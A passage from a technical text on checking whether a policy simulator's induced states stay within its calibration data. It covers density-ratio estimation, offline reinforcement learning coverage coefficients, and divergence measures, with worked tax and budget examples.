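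Estimates can fail below 20 nats, however. In Rhodes and colleagues' example, one distribution is a million times narrower than the other, a gap of only about 13 nats. The classifier had a single parameter to fit and 10,000 samples from each distribution, but its estimate was still far off. Increasing the sample exponentially reduced the error only linearly. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) traces this difficulty to the classifier's loss, which becomes flatter around the correct answer as the distributions move apart, so very different ratios fit almost equally well.

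The remedy that Rhodes and colleagues propose is to build a chain of intermediate samples between the two distributions and estimate the ratio for each neighbouring pair. The overall ratio is the product

p₀/pₘ = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (pₘ₋₁/pₘ).

Each classifier then has a harder task, so its probabilities are more informative about the ratio. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier is trained on one pair of neighbouring samples, but the analyst applies it to states from the two original distributions, which may be absent from its training data. Its method instead trains one classifier on all the samples at once. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the mismatch and did not find it a problem in their experiments, though they thought it needed more analysis.

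This dispute has limited importance for a policy analyst. A better estimate can correct a classifier's ratio from a thousand to a billion, but at either ratio there is too little data to check the simulator. Accurate ratios are most useful for policies at a moderate distance, where the effective sample size might be either 20 or 120.

### Whole histories and single years

For a policy that acts every year, the analyst can compute a ratio for each year or for a region's whole history. The region's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the ratio for a history is the product of the yearly action ratios. If each action is 1.5 times as likely under the new policy as in the data, the ratio is 1.5 after one year and about 58 (1.5¹⁰) after ten.

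*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) shows that the variance of such products can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In its example, the states are arranged in a circle. The old policy moves clockwise with some probability, and the new one moves anticlockwise with the same probability. If that probability is 0.6, an anticlockwise step has a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and a clockwise step has a ratio of 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. In the long run, both policies visit every state equally often, so every state ratio is 1 and the ratio for a state and action equals the ratio for one step.

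| Steps | Mean square, whole histories | Effective share of the histories | Mean square, single steps | Effective share of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 86% | 1.17 | 86% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 21% | 1.17 | 86% |
| 50 | About 2,200 | 0.04% | 1.17 | 86% |

The new policy looks farther from the calibration data as the record gets longer if we compare whole histories, even though it leads only to states that appear in the data. Ratios of state frequencies avoid this problem, provided the state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as how long a subsidy has been in place.

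State ratios are harder to obtain because the induced frequencies depend on how the economy responds. Liu and colleagues estimate them from recorded transitions, without a simulator. Suppose a record of 300 region-years contains 200 normal years and 100 slumps, and each region had an even chance of a subsidy every year. The slumps followed these years:

| Previous year | Slumps that followed |
|---|---|
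| Normal, with a subsidy | 10 |
| Normal, no subsidy | 30 |
| Slump, with a subsidy | 20 |
| Slump, no subsidy | 40 |

Under a policy that pays the subsidy everywhere, subsidised years have an action ratio of 2 and the others a ratio of 0. In the long run, the reweighted transitions into slumps must equal the reweighted number of slumps:

100 × w(slump) = 2 × 10 × w(normal) + 2 × 20 × w(slump).

Therefore, w(slump) is a third of w(normal). Since the ratios average 1 over the 300 region-years, w(normal) is 1.29 and w(slump) is 0.43. The subsidy would reduce slumps from 33 to 14 per cent of years.

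With continuous states, hardly any two transitions end in the same state, so the analyst cannot balance the flows state by state. Liu and colleagues instead measure the imbalance with a large class of test functions and seek the ratio that minimizes the worst imbalance. Their method requires the propensities of past actions, which analysts of economic policy rarely know.

*DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow et al., 2019) needs neither the propensities nor the action ratios, and it works even when many unknown policies produced the data. It starts from the same least-squares objective as uLSIF, whose second term requires an average over the states the policy would visit. DualDICE replaces w with the difference between a function's value this period and its discounted expected value next period under the policy. Adding up these differences over all periods cancels everything except the function's value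 in the first period, so the second term depends only on the policy's starting states, which are known.

The estimated ratios still need checking. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) ran DualDICE on simulated robot tasks and reported that some of the estimates were negative. The method also assumes that the true ratios are bounded, and therefore that the policy stays within the support of the data. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, note that in language model training, ratios for whole histories vary too much to be practical, and ratios for states, which are pieces of text, are hard to estimate.

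An estimate from recorded transitions is most useful as a check on a tax simulator's predictions. If the simulator predicts slumps in 5 per cent of years under the subsidy and the estimate from the transitions is 14 per cent, the simulator probably gets the transitions wrong in states with plenty of data.

### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, without taking new actions to collect more data. Theorists in this field call the maximum density ratio a concentrability coefficient and use it to calculate how much data a method needs. They may require the ratio to stay below some limit for every policy the designer might consider (all-policy coverage) or for only one policy, usually the best one (single-policy coverage).

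All-policy coverage is hard to achieve. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) points out that data spread evenly over all states and actions satisfy it, but with a coefficient that grows with the number of states. If 1,000 state-action pairs are equally common in the data, a policy that stays in one of them has a density ratio of 1,000.

Single-policy coverage is enough only if the designer's search allows for uncertainty. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two options whose true average payoffs are 1 and 0. Suppose the record contains 199 noisy results for the better option and one for the worse. The data cover the better option almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 200/199. Yet a designer who picks the option with the higher recorded average will choose wrongly about 16 per cent of the time, because the worse option's single result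 may be high by chance. More results for the better option would not help.

The solution is to subtract a penalty from each option's estimated value, with a smaller penalty for options that have more observations. In this example, Chen and colleagues' penalty at 95 per cent confidence is 0.23 for the better option and 3.2 for the worse one, so a lucky result hardly ever decides the choice. The same problem arises when an optimisation program uses a fitted simulator to search thousands of tax rules, because it will tend to find rules whose results the simulator overestimates. Without a penalty for poor coverage, the search would be safe only if the data covered every rule in it.

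With such a penalty, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to the coefficient of the best policy. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound. In the hardest cases, every method needs at least a constant times

number of states × coefficient / (permitted shortfall from the best result)²

observations, multiplied by the cube of the planning horizon. A coefficient of 8 instead of 4 therefore doubles the data requirement. When the coefficient is infinite, as Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes, no method can be relied on to improve the policy without further assumptions.

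The plain maximum can overstate how poorly the data cover a policy that keeps returning to a few states. If 100 states are equally common in the data and a policy keeps a region in one of them, the maximum ratio is 100. But the analyst needs to understand only that one state, and has as much data on it as on any other. Chen and colleagues describe a clipped version that caps each state's induced share at one divided by the number of states, which gives a coefficient of 1 in this example.

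Even with good coverage, learning can take an impractical amount of data. Che lists a case where this happens although the data cover every policy and the model class contains the true long-run value of every policy. This problem disappears if the data consist of whole histories instead of isolated transitions. Regional panels usually contain whole histories, though often short ones.

### Coefficients that depend on the model

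The maximum ratio treats every state as if data from other states revealed nothing about it. A simulator assumes that such data is informative, and weaker coefficients take its assumptions into account. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work by Xie and co-authors in using a coefficient that considers only the errors the model class can produce. This coefficient measures the most that the mean square of any such error can grow from the data to the policy, and it can never exceed the maximum ratio.

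In the three-state example, suppose the simulator assumes that people behave alike at 6 and 10 per cent unemployment. It then has the same error in both states, and the relevant ratio is the ratio of their combined shares, 0.50/0.30 = 1.67. If the simulator instead assumes that hours depend linearly on unemployment, and only the intercept and slope may be wrong, the error is also linear in unemployment. The table gives the largest possible errors under the policy, relative to the mean squared error on the data.

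| Assumption about the simulator's error | Mean squared error | Square of the average error |
|---|---|---|
| Can differ freely between the three states | 4 | 1.52 |
| A straight line in unemployment | 3.08 | 1.46 |
| The same at 6% and 10% unemployment | 1.67 | 1.19 |

In the last column, positive and negative errors can cancel. The figure of 1.46 is an example of linear coverage, which Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, give as

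(average variables under the policy)′ × Σ⁻¹ × (average variables under the policy),

where Σ contains the average squares and products of the variables in the data. If the variables include a constant, the result is 1 + D², where D is the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's average state. Linear coverage is therefore essentially the leverage of that state multiplied by the number of observations.

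A policy can therefore have good coverage in states that no region has ever reached. Suppose a policy holds every region at a 42 per cent tax rate, and tax rates in the data have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3. The density ratio is infinite. Linear coverage is 1 + 4² = 17, so the 200 region-years determine the prediction about as well as 12 observations at 42 per cent would. That is correct if hours depend linearly on the tax rate, but the coefficient, like leverage, does not show whether they do. The same policy can be infinitely far from the data or fairly close to them, depending on how much the analyst assumes.

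Linear coverage also uses only the average state, so the earlier rule that alternates between two states, each with a D² of 10, gets the best possible score of 1. This score is right for a truly linear model, because the errors in the two states cancel. Amortila and colleagues mention a stricter version that averages the distance √(1 + D²) over all the policy's states, which gives this rule a score of 3.3.

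Their own contribution is a coefficient called feature-dynamics coverage, which connects these definitions. It applies when the analyst estimates a policy's long-run outcome as a linear function of chosen variables, or features. The true long-run outcome must be such a function, but the economy itself need not be linear. The calculation has three steps:

1. From the data, find the best linear prediction of next year's features under the policy from this year's.
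2. Starting from the policy's initial average, apply that prediction repeatedly and take the discounted average of the results.
3. Compute the linear coverage of that average.

The coefficient therefore measures how well the data cover the features that a simplified linear system would reach, which may differ from those the economy would reach. The two agree under Bellman completeness, the condition that any linear prediction of long-run outcomes, when worked back one year, is also linear in the features. Under this condition, the new coefficient equals ordinary linear coverage.

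If each state-action pair has its own indicator variable, the coefficient equals the mean square of the density ratio. If the analyst groups states, it equals the mean square of the ratio in a coarse model with transitions averaged over each group. The 1.52 in the three-state example is a grouped coefficient if the simulator moves regions between the three unemployment groups at their average recorded rates.

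For large samples, the error bound that Amortila and colleagues prove is proportional to the square root of the coefficient divided by the number of observations, so quadrupling the coefficient doubles the bound. They criticise an older measure, which is based on how close the estimator's equations are to having no unique solution, because it changes when the analyst rescales the features, such as by recording hours in minutes. Rescaling does not affect the new coefficient, but the coefficient can still be infinite or uninformative because the simplified system may grow without limit even when the real economy is stable.

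### What the data and the simulator cannot supply

The numerator of the density ratio usually comes from the simulator, so its errors affect every coefficient. Suppose the simulator predicts 10 per cent unemployment in 20 per cent of years under the new tax rule, but the true share would be 40 per cent, with the two lower unemployment levels in 35 and 25 per cent of years. The true maximum ratio would be 8 and the mean square 3.6. The analyst would report an effective sample size of 66 per cent when the correct figure was 28 per cent.

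Estimates from recorded transitions do not need the simulator, but they cannot track a policy into states the data does not cover. Amortila and colleagues also prove a version of their bound that uses only quantities the analyst can calculate from the sample, though it still requires the true long-run outcome to be linear in the features. Bellman completeness is no easier to confirm, and Steier describes it as rarely checkable in practice. The coefficient for the best policy cannot be calculated because nobody knows which policy is best. Chen and colleagues' penalty method works without that coefficient, but the designer still cannot calculate in advance how much data will be enough.

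The numerator is more trustworthy for a region's first departure from the well-covered states than for what follows. A region that starts in those states must also leave from one of them, so the chance and timing of its first departure depend only on transitions that the data cover, as long as the data also cover the policy's actions there. A simulator that is accurate on those transitions will predict the first departure well, even if it is wrong about everything afterwards. If 30 per cent of simulated regions leave the well-covered states within five years, the analyst can trust that figure more than any ratio for the states they reach later.

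## Divergence between induced and observed states

A divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. Coverage coefficients use density ratios, so their usual forms depend only on how often each state occurs. Some divergences also account for how far apart the states are, which matters when a policy leads to states entirely outside the data. To calculate any of them, the analyst needs a sample of the states the policy would produce.

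### Running the policy

The analyst generates the sample with the simulator:

1. Start from the regions' latest recorded states and run the proposed policy for, say, ten years.
2. Repeat with 500 random seeds, each of which produces a different sequence of shocks. With 20 regions, this gives 100,000 simulated region-years.
3. Decide which years to keep.
4. Compare those years with the calibration data, using the same variables, defined in the same way.

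Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, used much the same method to compare policies for simulated robots and games. They ran each policy many times, stored every state it reached, and compared the collections. Some measures needed many runs per policy before their results stabilized, so the calculation is worth repeating with new seeds. Extra seeds reduce noise only in the simulated sample, because the observed record still has 200 region-years.

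The measured divergence can depend on which years are compared. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) calibrated a simulator to American data and ran a scenario in which the government borrows heavily at first. Its debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2014 to 180 per cent in 2018, then falls to 121 per cent by 2024 and stays there. The reference path also reaches 121 per cent in 2024. An analyst who discarded the first ten years as a transition would see identical debt ratios and miss the peak. Pooling every year to 2050 would include the peak but dilute it with more than 25 years of a constant debt ratio.

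Discarding the transition makes sense if the question is about the long run and the starting point is arbitrary. A finance ministry has to operate during the transition, so it should keep those years and analyze them separately.

A mismatch in definitions can look like distance between induced and observed states. Mi and colleagues compared their simulator with an older life-cycle model, but they did not treat the two wealth series as directly comparable because one covered people aged 65 and over and the other covered retirees.

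### The control run

A simulator seldom reproduces the past exactly, so its states would differ from the data even if policy had not changed. The analyst should therefore simulate the historical policy too and measure how far the resulting states are from the data.

In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) tested a simulator of a large retailer's stock orders by rerunning the policies the retailer had actually used. They used the real demand and delivery times, and restarted from the real stock levels every week. The simulated total of incoming goods still missed the real total by an average of 13.2 per cent in one deployment and 11.8 per cent in another. If a new policy appeared to change incoming goods by 15 per cent, most of that change could be due to the simulator's misfit.

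Misfit also varies between variables. Mi and colleagues predicted the behaviour of surveyed households from their observed starting points. The predicted and actual distributions overlapped by 94.9 per cent for consumption but only 78.0 per cent for hours worked. In the survey, 24.1 per cent of people worked no hours, but only 7.0 per cent of the predictions fell below zero, which would count as no work. A tax analyst without a control run might attribute a 22 per cent gap in hours entirely to the new tax.

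The control has to run the same way as the proposal. When Wang and colleagues ran the simulator without weekly resets, the R² for individual products' deliveries fell from 0.47 to 0.12. A control that restarts from real data every year would therefore understate the misfit in a ten-year simulation. If past governments followed no explicit rule, the analyst can replay the recorded tax rates or fit a rule to them. Replayed rates do not respond to the simulated state of the economy, and a fitted rule adds its own error.

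In the example with three unemployment levels, the shares are 70, 25 and 5 per cent in the data and 50, 30 and 20 per cent under the new rule, so the total variation distance (defined below) is 0.20. Suppose the control, a simulation under the historical policy, gives shares of 65, 27 and 8 per cent. The control is then 0.05 from the data and 0.15 from the new rule, so a quarter of the 0.20 gap could be misfit. If the control instead gives 75, 22 and 3 per cent, it is still 0.05 from the data but 0.25 from the new rule, so the misfit hides part of the policy's effect. Subtracting the control's distance from the proposal's would be wrong in this second case, so all three distances are worth reporting.

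Researchers usually estimate a policy's effect by comparing two simulated runs. Mi and colleagues give both runs the same starting state and random seed. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, compares branches that share a history. These comparisons remove misfit common to both runs, but they do not use the calibration data, so they cannot show whether the policy produces states outside the range of that data.

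Sampling noise sets another lower limit on the divergence that can be detected. If the 200 region-years were independent, their three shares would differ from the true shares by a total variation distance of about 0.03 on average. Dependence between years would increase that distance.

### Total variation and KL divergence

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares:

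½ × (|0.50 − 0.70| + |0.30 − 0.25| + |0.20 − 0.05|) = 0.20.

Total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0 to 1, and one minus this distance is the overlap that Mi and colleagues report. It depends only on how much probability moves, not how far, so moving the same probability from 4 to 6 per cent unemployment counts the same as moving it from 4 to 10 per cent.

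For continuous variables, the analyst has to group the values into bins, because otherwise no simulated tax rate exactly matches a recorded one and total variation is always 1. Very wide bins, however, hide real differences. The number of bins also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Kanervisto and colleagues used ten bins per variable, and their calculation ran out of memory for a walking robot with 24 variables, where a full grid would have 10²⁴ cells.

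The KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio under the policy, is also easy to calculate here:

KL(induced, observed) = 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.70) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.25) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) = 0.16 nats.

Most of the total comes from 10 per cent unemployment, which contributes 0.28 nats. The states that become rarer contribute negative amounts. KL therefore rises most when a policy makes rare states common.

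The order of the two distributions matters. KL(observed, induced) averages over the data instead of over the policy's states, and here it is 0.12 nats. The difference can be much larger:

| Unemployment under the policy | KL(induced, observed) | KL(observed, induced) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% in 75% of years, 6% in 25%, never 10% | 0.05 | Infinite |
| As in the data, but 15% in one year in 100 instead of 4% | Infinite | 0.01 |

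The policy in the first row abolishes slumps and leads only to states in the data, while the policy in the second row sometimes leads to a state that no region has experienced. The analyst needs KL(induced, observed) to find out whether a policy leads to states outside the data.

Infinite values are also KL's main practical weakness, because a bin may be empty only because the record is short. Kanervisto and colleagues chose total variation over KL for their binned data because so many bins were empty. A common fix is to add a fraction of an observation to each empty bin. If a policy spends 20 per cent of years in a state with no observations, that state contributes about 0.9 nats when the fraction is a half and 2.1 when it is a thousandth, so the result mostly reflects the analyst's choice of fraction.

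Another option is to fit a normal distribution to each sample, since KL between two normal distributions has a simple formula. The result is finite if both distributions have nonzero variance in every direction, but it can be badly wrong when states form clusters. The ratio estimators described earlier can also estimate KL, by averaging the log ratio over simulated states, but they have the same difficulties where the samples barely overlap.

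### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move as well as how much. If each distribution is a pile of earth, it is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. In the three-state example, 20 per cent of the probability moves from 4 to 6 per cent unemployment, and 15 per cent moves on from 6 to 10:

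0.20 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.0 percentage point.

With one variable and two samples of equal size, the analyst sorts both samples, pairs their values in order, and averages the gaps. With several variables, a computer has to search for the pairing with the smallest average distance. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, note that the time needed to solve this exactly grows with the cube of the sample size. Estimates from samples are also biased, and the number of observations needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the number of variables. The analyst must also choose a scale for each variable, as with nearest-neighbour distance.

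The sliced Wasserstein distance is faster to compute. It projects both samples onto many randomly chosen lines, calculates the one-dimensional distance on each, and averages the results. It understates changes confined to a few variables, because most random lines are nearly at right angles to those changes. If a policy changes one variable out of 100, the shift on a typical line is only about a tenth of its real size. Many tax reforms change only a few variables, so it is safer to add lines along the variables the policy is meant to change.

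A permutation test shows whether such a distance exceeds sampling noise. The analyst shuffles the labels "simulated" and "observed" many times and checks how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) proves that such a test keeps the false positive rate at the chosen level even in small samples. With regional data, the analyst should shuffle the labels of all years in a region together.

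### Maximum mean discrepancy and the classifier test

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages of chosen features of the state. If the only feature is the tax rate, MMD is the difference between the two average tax rates. Adding the square of the tax rate makes it depend on the spread as well. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two states are, replaces the list of features. With the common Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Its square is

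average similarity within the simulated states + average similarity within the observed states − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

The analyst can estimate a kernel-based divergence directly from pairs of states, but choosing the kernel's bandwidth, the distance over which similarity fades, is difficult. A very small bandwidth makes every state look different from every other, and a very large one makes them all look alike. In both cases the estimate approaches zero, even for very different distributions. A common choice is the median distance between states in the combined sample.

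The classifier two-sample test trains the same kind of classifier as the ratio estimators but reports its accuracy on held-out cases. When the two samples are the same size, 50 per cent accuracy means that the classifier cannot tell them apart, and 100 per cent means that they hardly overlap. The best possible accuracy is (1 + total variation)/2, which is 60 per cent in the three-state example.

Bischoff and colleagues show that a weak classifier can understate divergence. In their example, the best possible accuracy is 65 per cent, but a neural network with too little data or too few units achieved only about 50 per cent. With many variables, high accuracy can come from many small differences, none of which would concern an economist on its own. If the variables are independent and normal and each shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation, the best accuracy is 55 per cent for one variable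 and 89 per cent for 100.

### When the policy leaves the data entirely

An earlier example compared policies that lead to steady tax rates of 41 and 70 per cent. Both rates are outside the data, which average 30 per cent. The table compares these policies with the three-state example. The MMD calculation uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points for recorded tax rates, and a bandwidth of 3 points in whichever variable is being compared.

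| Measure | Three-state example | Steady 41% tax | Steady 70% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| KL(induced, observed) | 0.16 nats | Infinite | Infinite |
| Best classifier accuracy | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Squared MMD | 0.05 | 1.53 | 1.58 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 point of unemployment | 11 points of tax | 40 points of tax |

Only the Wasserstein distance clearly separates a rate just above the recorded range from one far above it. MMD hardly distinguishes them because both rates are several bandwidths from the data. With a bandwidth of 30 percentage points, squared MMD would be 0.13 for the 41 per cent rate and 1.16 for the 70 per cent rate, but such a wide kernel would be less sensitive to fine differences within the recorded range.

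### A limit on the change in average error

The Wasserstein distance also limits how much the simulator's average error can change. Let L be the maximum slope of the error, the most that it can change per unit of distance between states. Then

|average error under the policy − average error on the data| ≤ L × Wasserstein distance.

The optimal transport plan moves the observed distribution onto the induced one with the smallest possible average distance, which is the Wasserstein distance. Along each move, the error changes by at most L times the distance moved. The average error therefore changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance.

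In the three-state example, the simulator's errors in weekly hours were 0.5, 1 and 2 hours at 4, 6 and 10 per cent unemployment. The error grows by 0.25 hours for each percentage point of unemployment, so the average error can change by at most 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.25 hours. It rises from 0.70 to 0.95 hours, exactly the limit, because the error grows at a constant rate and the policy moves probability only towards higher unemployment.

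Total variation gives a similar limit, equal to the total variation times the difference between the largest and smallest errors. Here the limit is 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30 hours. It is little use for a policy that leads to states outside the data, because nobody knows the largest error in states that no region has reached.

The Wasserstein limit has a similar problem, because L must also hold outside the data. The straight-line and curved models of weekly hours differ by 0.005 times the squared distance from a 30 per cent tax rate. Suppose the curved model is true and the simulator uses the straight line. Between 20 and 40 per cent, the steepest slope of the error is 0.1 hours per point. Using that slope for the steady 70 per cent rate gives a limit of 4 hours, but the average error rises by almost 8 hours. The true maximum slope between 20 and 70 per cent is 0.4, which would give a correct but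 loose limit of 16 hours. Like the density-ratio bounds, the Wasserstein limit also requires the error in each state to stay the same under the new policy.

### The simulator predicts its own distance from the data

As with density ratios, the simulator's errors carry over to the divergence. If the simulator omits behaviour that would take people out of the recorded states, the measured divergence will be too small. Suppose a new rule sets a 38 per cent tax rate in one region, and high earners respond by moving to the next. A simulator that doesn't model migration may predict an economy much like those in the record.

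*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gives an example that can be worked exactly. Users make requests A and B equally often. Under an old, accommodating assistant, every A request and half of the B requests succeed, so two-thirds of successful conversations start with A. A simulator trained on these conversations reproduces that share. A stricter assistant then reduces the success rates to 50 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B, which raises the true share of A to five-sixths. The simulator still produces two-thirds, even though it has learned the old data perfectly. The total variation distance between its successful conversations and the old ones is therefore zero, when the true distance under the stricter assistant is 0.17.

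Such gaps are likely in policy work. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (2026), a benchmark of 96 public-policy cases, criticizes evaluations for often treating institutions as fixed. In practice, people adapt to a policy, game it, and shift its burdens onto others.

Refitting the simulator does not improve its predictions for actions that nobody takes, as in the retail example at the start. Parikh and colleagues' refitted model keeps its old prediction for those actions, a result they call lock-in.

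A partial remedy is to record the first year in which each simulated region leaves the well-covered states. That year depends only on transitions that the data cover, provided that the data also cover the policy's actions. If the policy sets an unprecedented tax rate in a familiar slump, the data fail to cover its actions from the first year. Small errors in the yearly chance of leaving also add up. Suppose the true chance is 4 per cent and the simulator puts it at 2 per cent. Over ten years, 34 per cent of regions would leave, but the simulator would predict 18 per cent. In 200 region-years of data, we would expect about eight departures at the true rate and four at the simulator's rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

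The analyst can also rerun the policy with many sets of behavioural parameters that fit the data about equally well, then report the range of divergences. This shows whether the result depends on, for example, how strongly working hours respond to tax. But no parameter value will produce migration in a simulator whose equations leave it out. *G-Sim* (2025), a method for building simulators with language models, distinguishes a simulator's structure from its numerical parameters and lets users replace individual modules. Adding a migration module would test whether the omission affects the divergence, but the analyst must first notice that migration is missing.

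Comparing several simulators can reveal omissions that no one had considered. When Mi and colleagues ran the early-borrowing scenario in their simulator and in the life-cycle model, both predicted higher consumption and lower total investment in the short run. But productive capital stayed on its reference path in their simulator and fell by 1.5 per cent in the life-cycle model. Mi and colleagues note that the comparison cannot establish which model is right, because nobody has observed the outcome.

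Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than disagreement, because simulators often share data and assumptions. Neither model predicted the 2020 fall in output in long forecasts starting from 2014. Random seeds vary only the shocks a simulator includes, and neither model included a pandemic. A cautious analyst would add severe shocks by hand and report the largest divergence that any simulator gives.

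Only observations under the new policy can settle the matter. When a change would not show up in data from the current policy, Parikh and colleagues recommend randomised experiments on a sample of units for a fixed period. They limit the loss from these experiments with a budget, but the simulator also calculates that loss, so the real loss can exceed the budget if the simulator is wrong about the tested actions.

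### Individuals and the whole population

The result also depends on whether a state describes one household or the whole population. Suppose each of the 200 region-years covers 1,000 workers. Unemployment averages 4.8 per cent in the three-state data, which gives 9,600 records of unemployed workers. Suppose a policy then leads to a steady unemployment rate of 20 per cent in every region.

| What a state describes | Total variation | KL(induced, observed) | Largest density ratio |
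|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, employed or unemployed | 0.15 | 0.15 nats | 4.2 |
| A region's unemployment rate | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

Each worker's state appears in the data, but no region has ever had this mix of states. Comparing individuals would be enough if workers did not affect one another. But an unemployed person's chance of finding work depends on how many others are looking, and the data show that chance only at unemployment rates of up to 10 per cent. Because social norms raise the same issue, *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (2026) starts its policy simulations from the observed share of people who follow a norm and projects that share forward.

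Conversely, a region's average can look ordinary when individual hours have changed greatly. If half the workers move to 60 hours a week and the other half to 12, the average is an ordinary 36, and the change is visible only in a comparison of individual hours. The control run also needs both individual and aggregate comparisons, because individual errors can partly cancel in a total or accumulate in one direction.

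Observations of population states are much scarcer than observations of individual ones. Mi and colleagues trained their consumption model on 32,401 pairs of household interviews, but their national data consisted of annual figures from 2014 to 2025. A dozen observations are too few to reliably estimate any divergence with several variables. The analyst therefore has to describe the population by the few aggregates through which people affect one another, such as the unemployment rate or the average wage. Regional data provide more cases, but they cannot show what happens when every region changes at once.

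## Why closeness in parameters and closeness in states come apart

Measuring the divergence between induced and observed states takes hundreds of simulated runs. A ministry might therefore prefer to limit how far its designer can move each policy parameter, for example to 0.1, because it can check that by subtraction. Such a limit keeps the economy near its past states only if similar parameters lead to similar states, which can be false even for a simple budget rule.

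### A gap that closes slowly

Suppose a government wants to hold public debt at a target share of GDP. Each year an independent, normally distributed shock with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point moves debt up or down, and a budget rule closes a fraction k of the existing gap:

next year's gap = (1 − k) × this year's gap + shock.

Because the shock is independent of the gap, their variances add. If the gap has variance V this year, it has variance (1 − k)²V + 1 next year. In the long run the two are equal, which gives

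V = 1/(1 − (1 − k)²).

| Change in k | Parameter distance | Standard deviation of the gap, before | After | KL(new, old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.05 to 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.2 points | 7.1 points | 1.16 nats |
| From 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.15 points | 1.01 points | 0.018 nats |

The last column uses the KL divergence formula for two normal distributions with the same mean, ½(r − 1 − ln r), where r is the new variance divided by the old one. The ratio is 4.9 for the first change and 0.76 for the second. The second change moves the parameter ten times as far, but its KL divergence is about 66 times smaller. Debt is more than 10 points from its target in about one year in 560 under k = 0.05, and in about one year in six under k = 0.01.

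The gap is a sum of past shocks, each partly faded. When k is 0.05, half of a shock remains after 13.5 years. When k is 0.01, half remains after 69 years, so the gap includes many more old shocks. When k is 0.5, half is gone after one year, and most of the gap is this year's shock. The rule cannot remove that shock until next year, so a stronger response can reduce the gap only slightly.

Comparing actions gives the wrong order too. At a gap of 3.2 points, lowering k from 0.05 to 0.01 changes the yearly correction by only 0.13 points of GDP. At a gap of 1.15 points, raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 changes it by 0.46 points.

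Part of the contrast comes from the choice of scale, because the first change divides k by five and the second less than doubles it. Proportional changes in k predict the change in states better, but still imperfectly. Doubling k from 0.01 to 0.02 gives a KL divergence of 0.095 nats, while doubling it from 0.5 to 1 gives 0.019. Above k = 1, the rule overshoots its target and the variance rises again. Increasing k from 1.9 to 1.99, a change of less than 5 per cent, raises the standard deviation from 2.3 points to 7.1.

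All these figures are for the long run. If the government lowers k from 0.05 to 0.01 today, the standard deviation is only 4.2 points after ten years and the KL divergence is 0.09 nats, so an analyst who simulates ten years would miss most of the change.

### From a change in actions to a change in states

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a general limit on how far states can move when a policy's actions change. Their result concerns the discounted distribution of states, in which each period counts γ times as much as the one before:

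sum of absolute differences between the state distributions ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × average total variation between the actions.

The average covers the states that the old policy visits. With total variation on both sides, the factor halves to γ/(1 − γ).

The proof tracks the probability displaced by a change in actions. In any state, changing a share of the actions redirects at most that share of next period's probability. In the worst case, the displaced probability never returns to where the old policy would have put it, so it counts in every later period, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which sum to 1/(1 − γ). The new policy's actions in states that the old one never visits don't affect the bound, because the proof already assumes that any probability reaching those states never returns.

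At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so an average change of 1 per cent in the actions allows a total variation of up to 0.99 between the state distributions, which is almost complete separation. Two policies that differ only in the first year can reach this limit. Suppose one of them abandons a currency peg that year and can never restore it. The first year has a weight of 1 per cent in the discounted average, so the average change in actions is 0.01. From the second year on, the two policies have no states in common, so the total variation is exactly 0.99.

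If the new policy instead acts differently 1 per cent of the time in every state, the two policies' state distributions diverge gradually, and the total variation between them can be at most 0.50. The effect also depends on the horizon. At γ = 0.9, which gives an average horizon of about ten periods, a 1 per cent change in actions moves at most 9 per cent of the probability between states.

Even a tight limit on changes in actions can leave the guarantee about states uninformative. In their experiments with simulated robots, Achiam and colleagues set γ to 0.995 and limited the average KL divergence between successive policies' actions to 0.01 nats. That limit allows an average total variation of up to 0.07 in the actions. Multiplying by γ/(1 − γ), which is 199, gives a bound of 14 for the states, but total variation can never exceed 1 anyway. To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.1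 in the states, the KL limit would have to be about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that steps small enough for their theoretical guarantee would be too small in practice, so they use a looser rule.

The bound is uninformative for most tax and budget rules because two rules that set different exact tax rates in each state have a total variation distance of 1, whether the rates differ by 0.1 percentage points or by 40.

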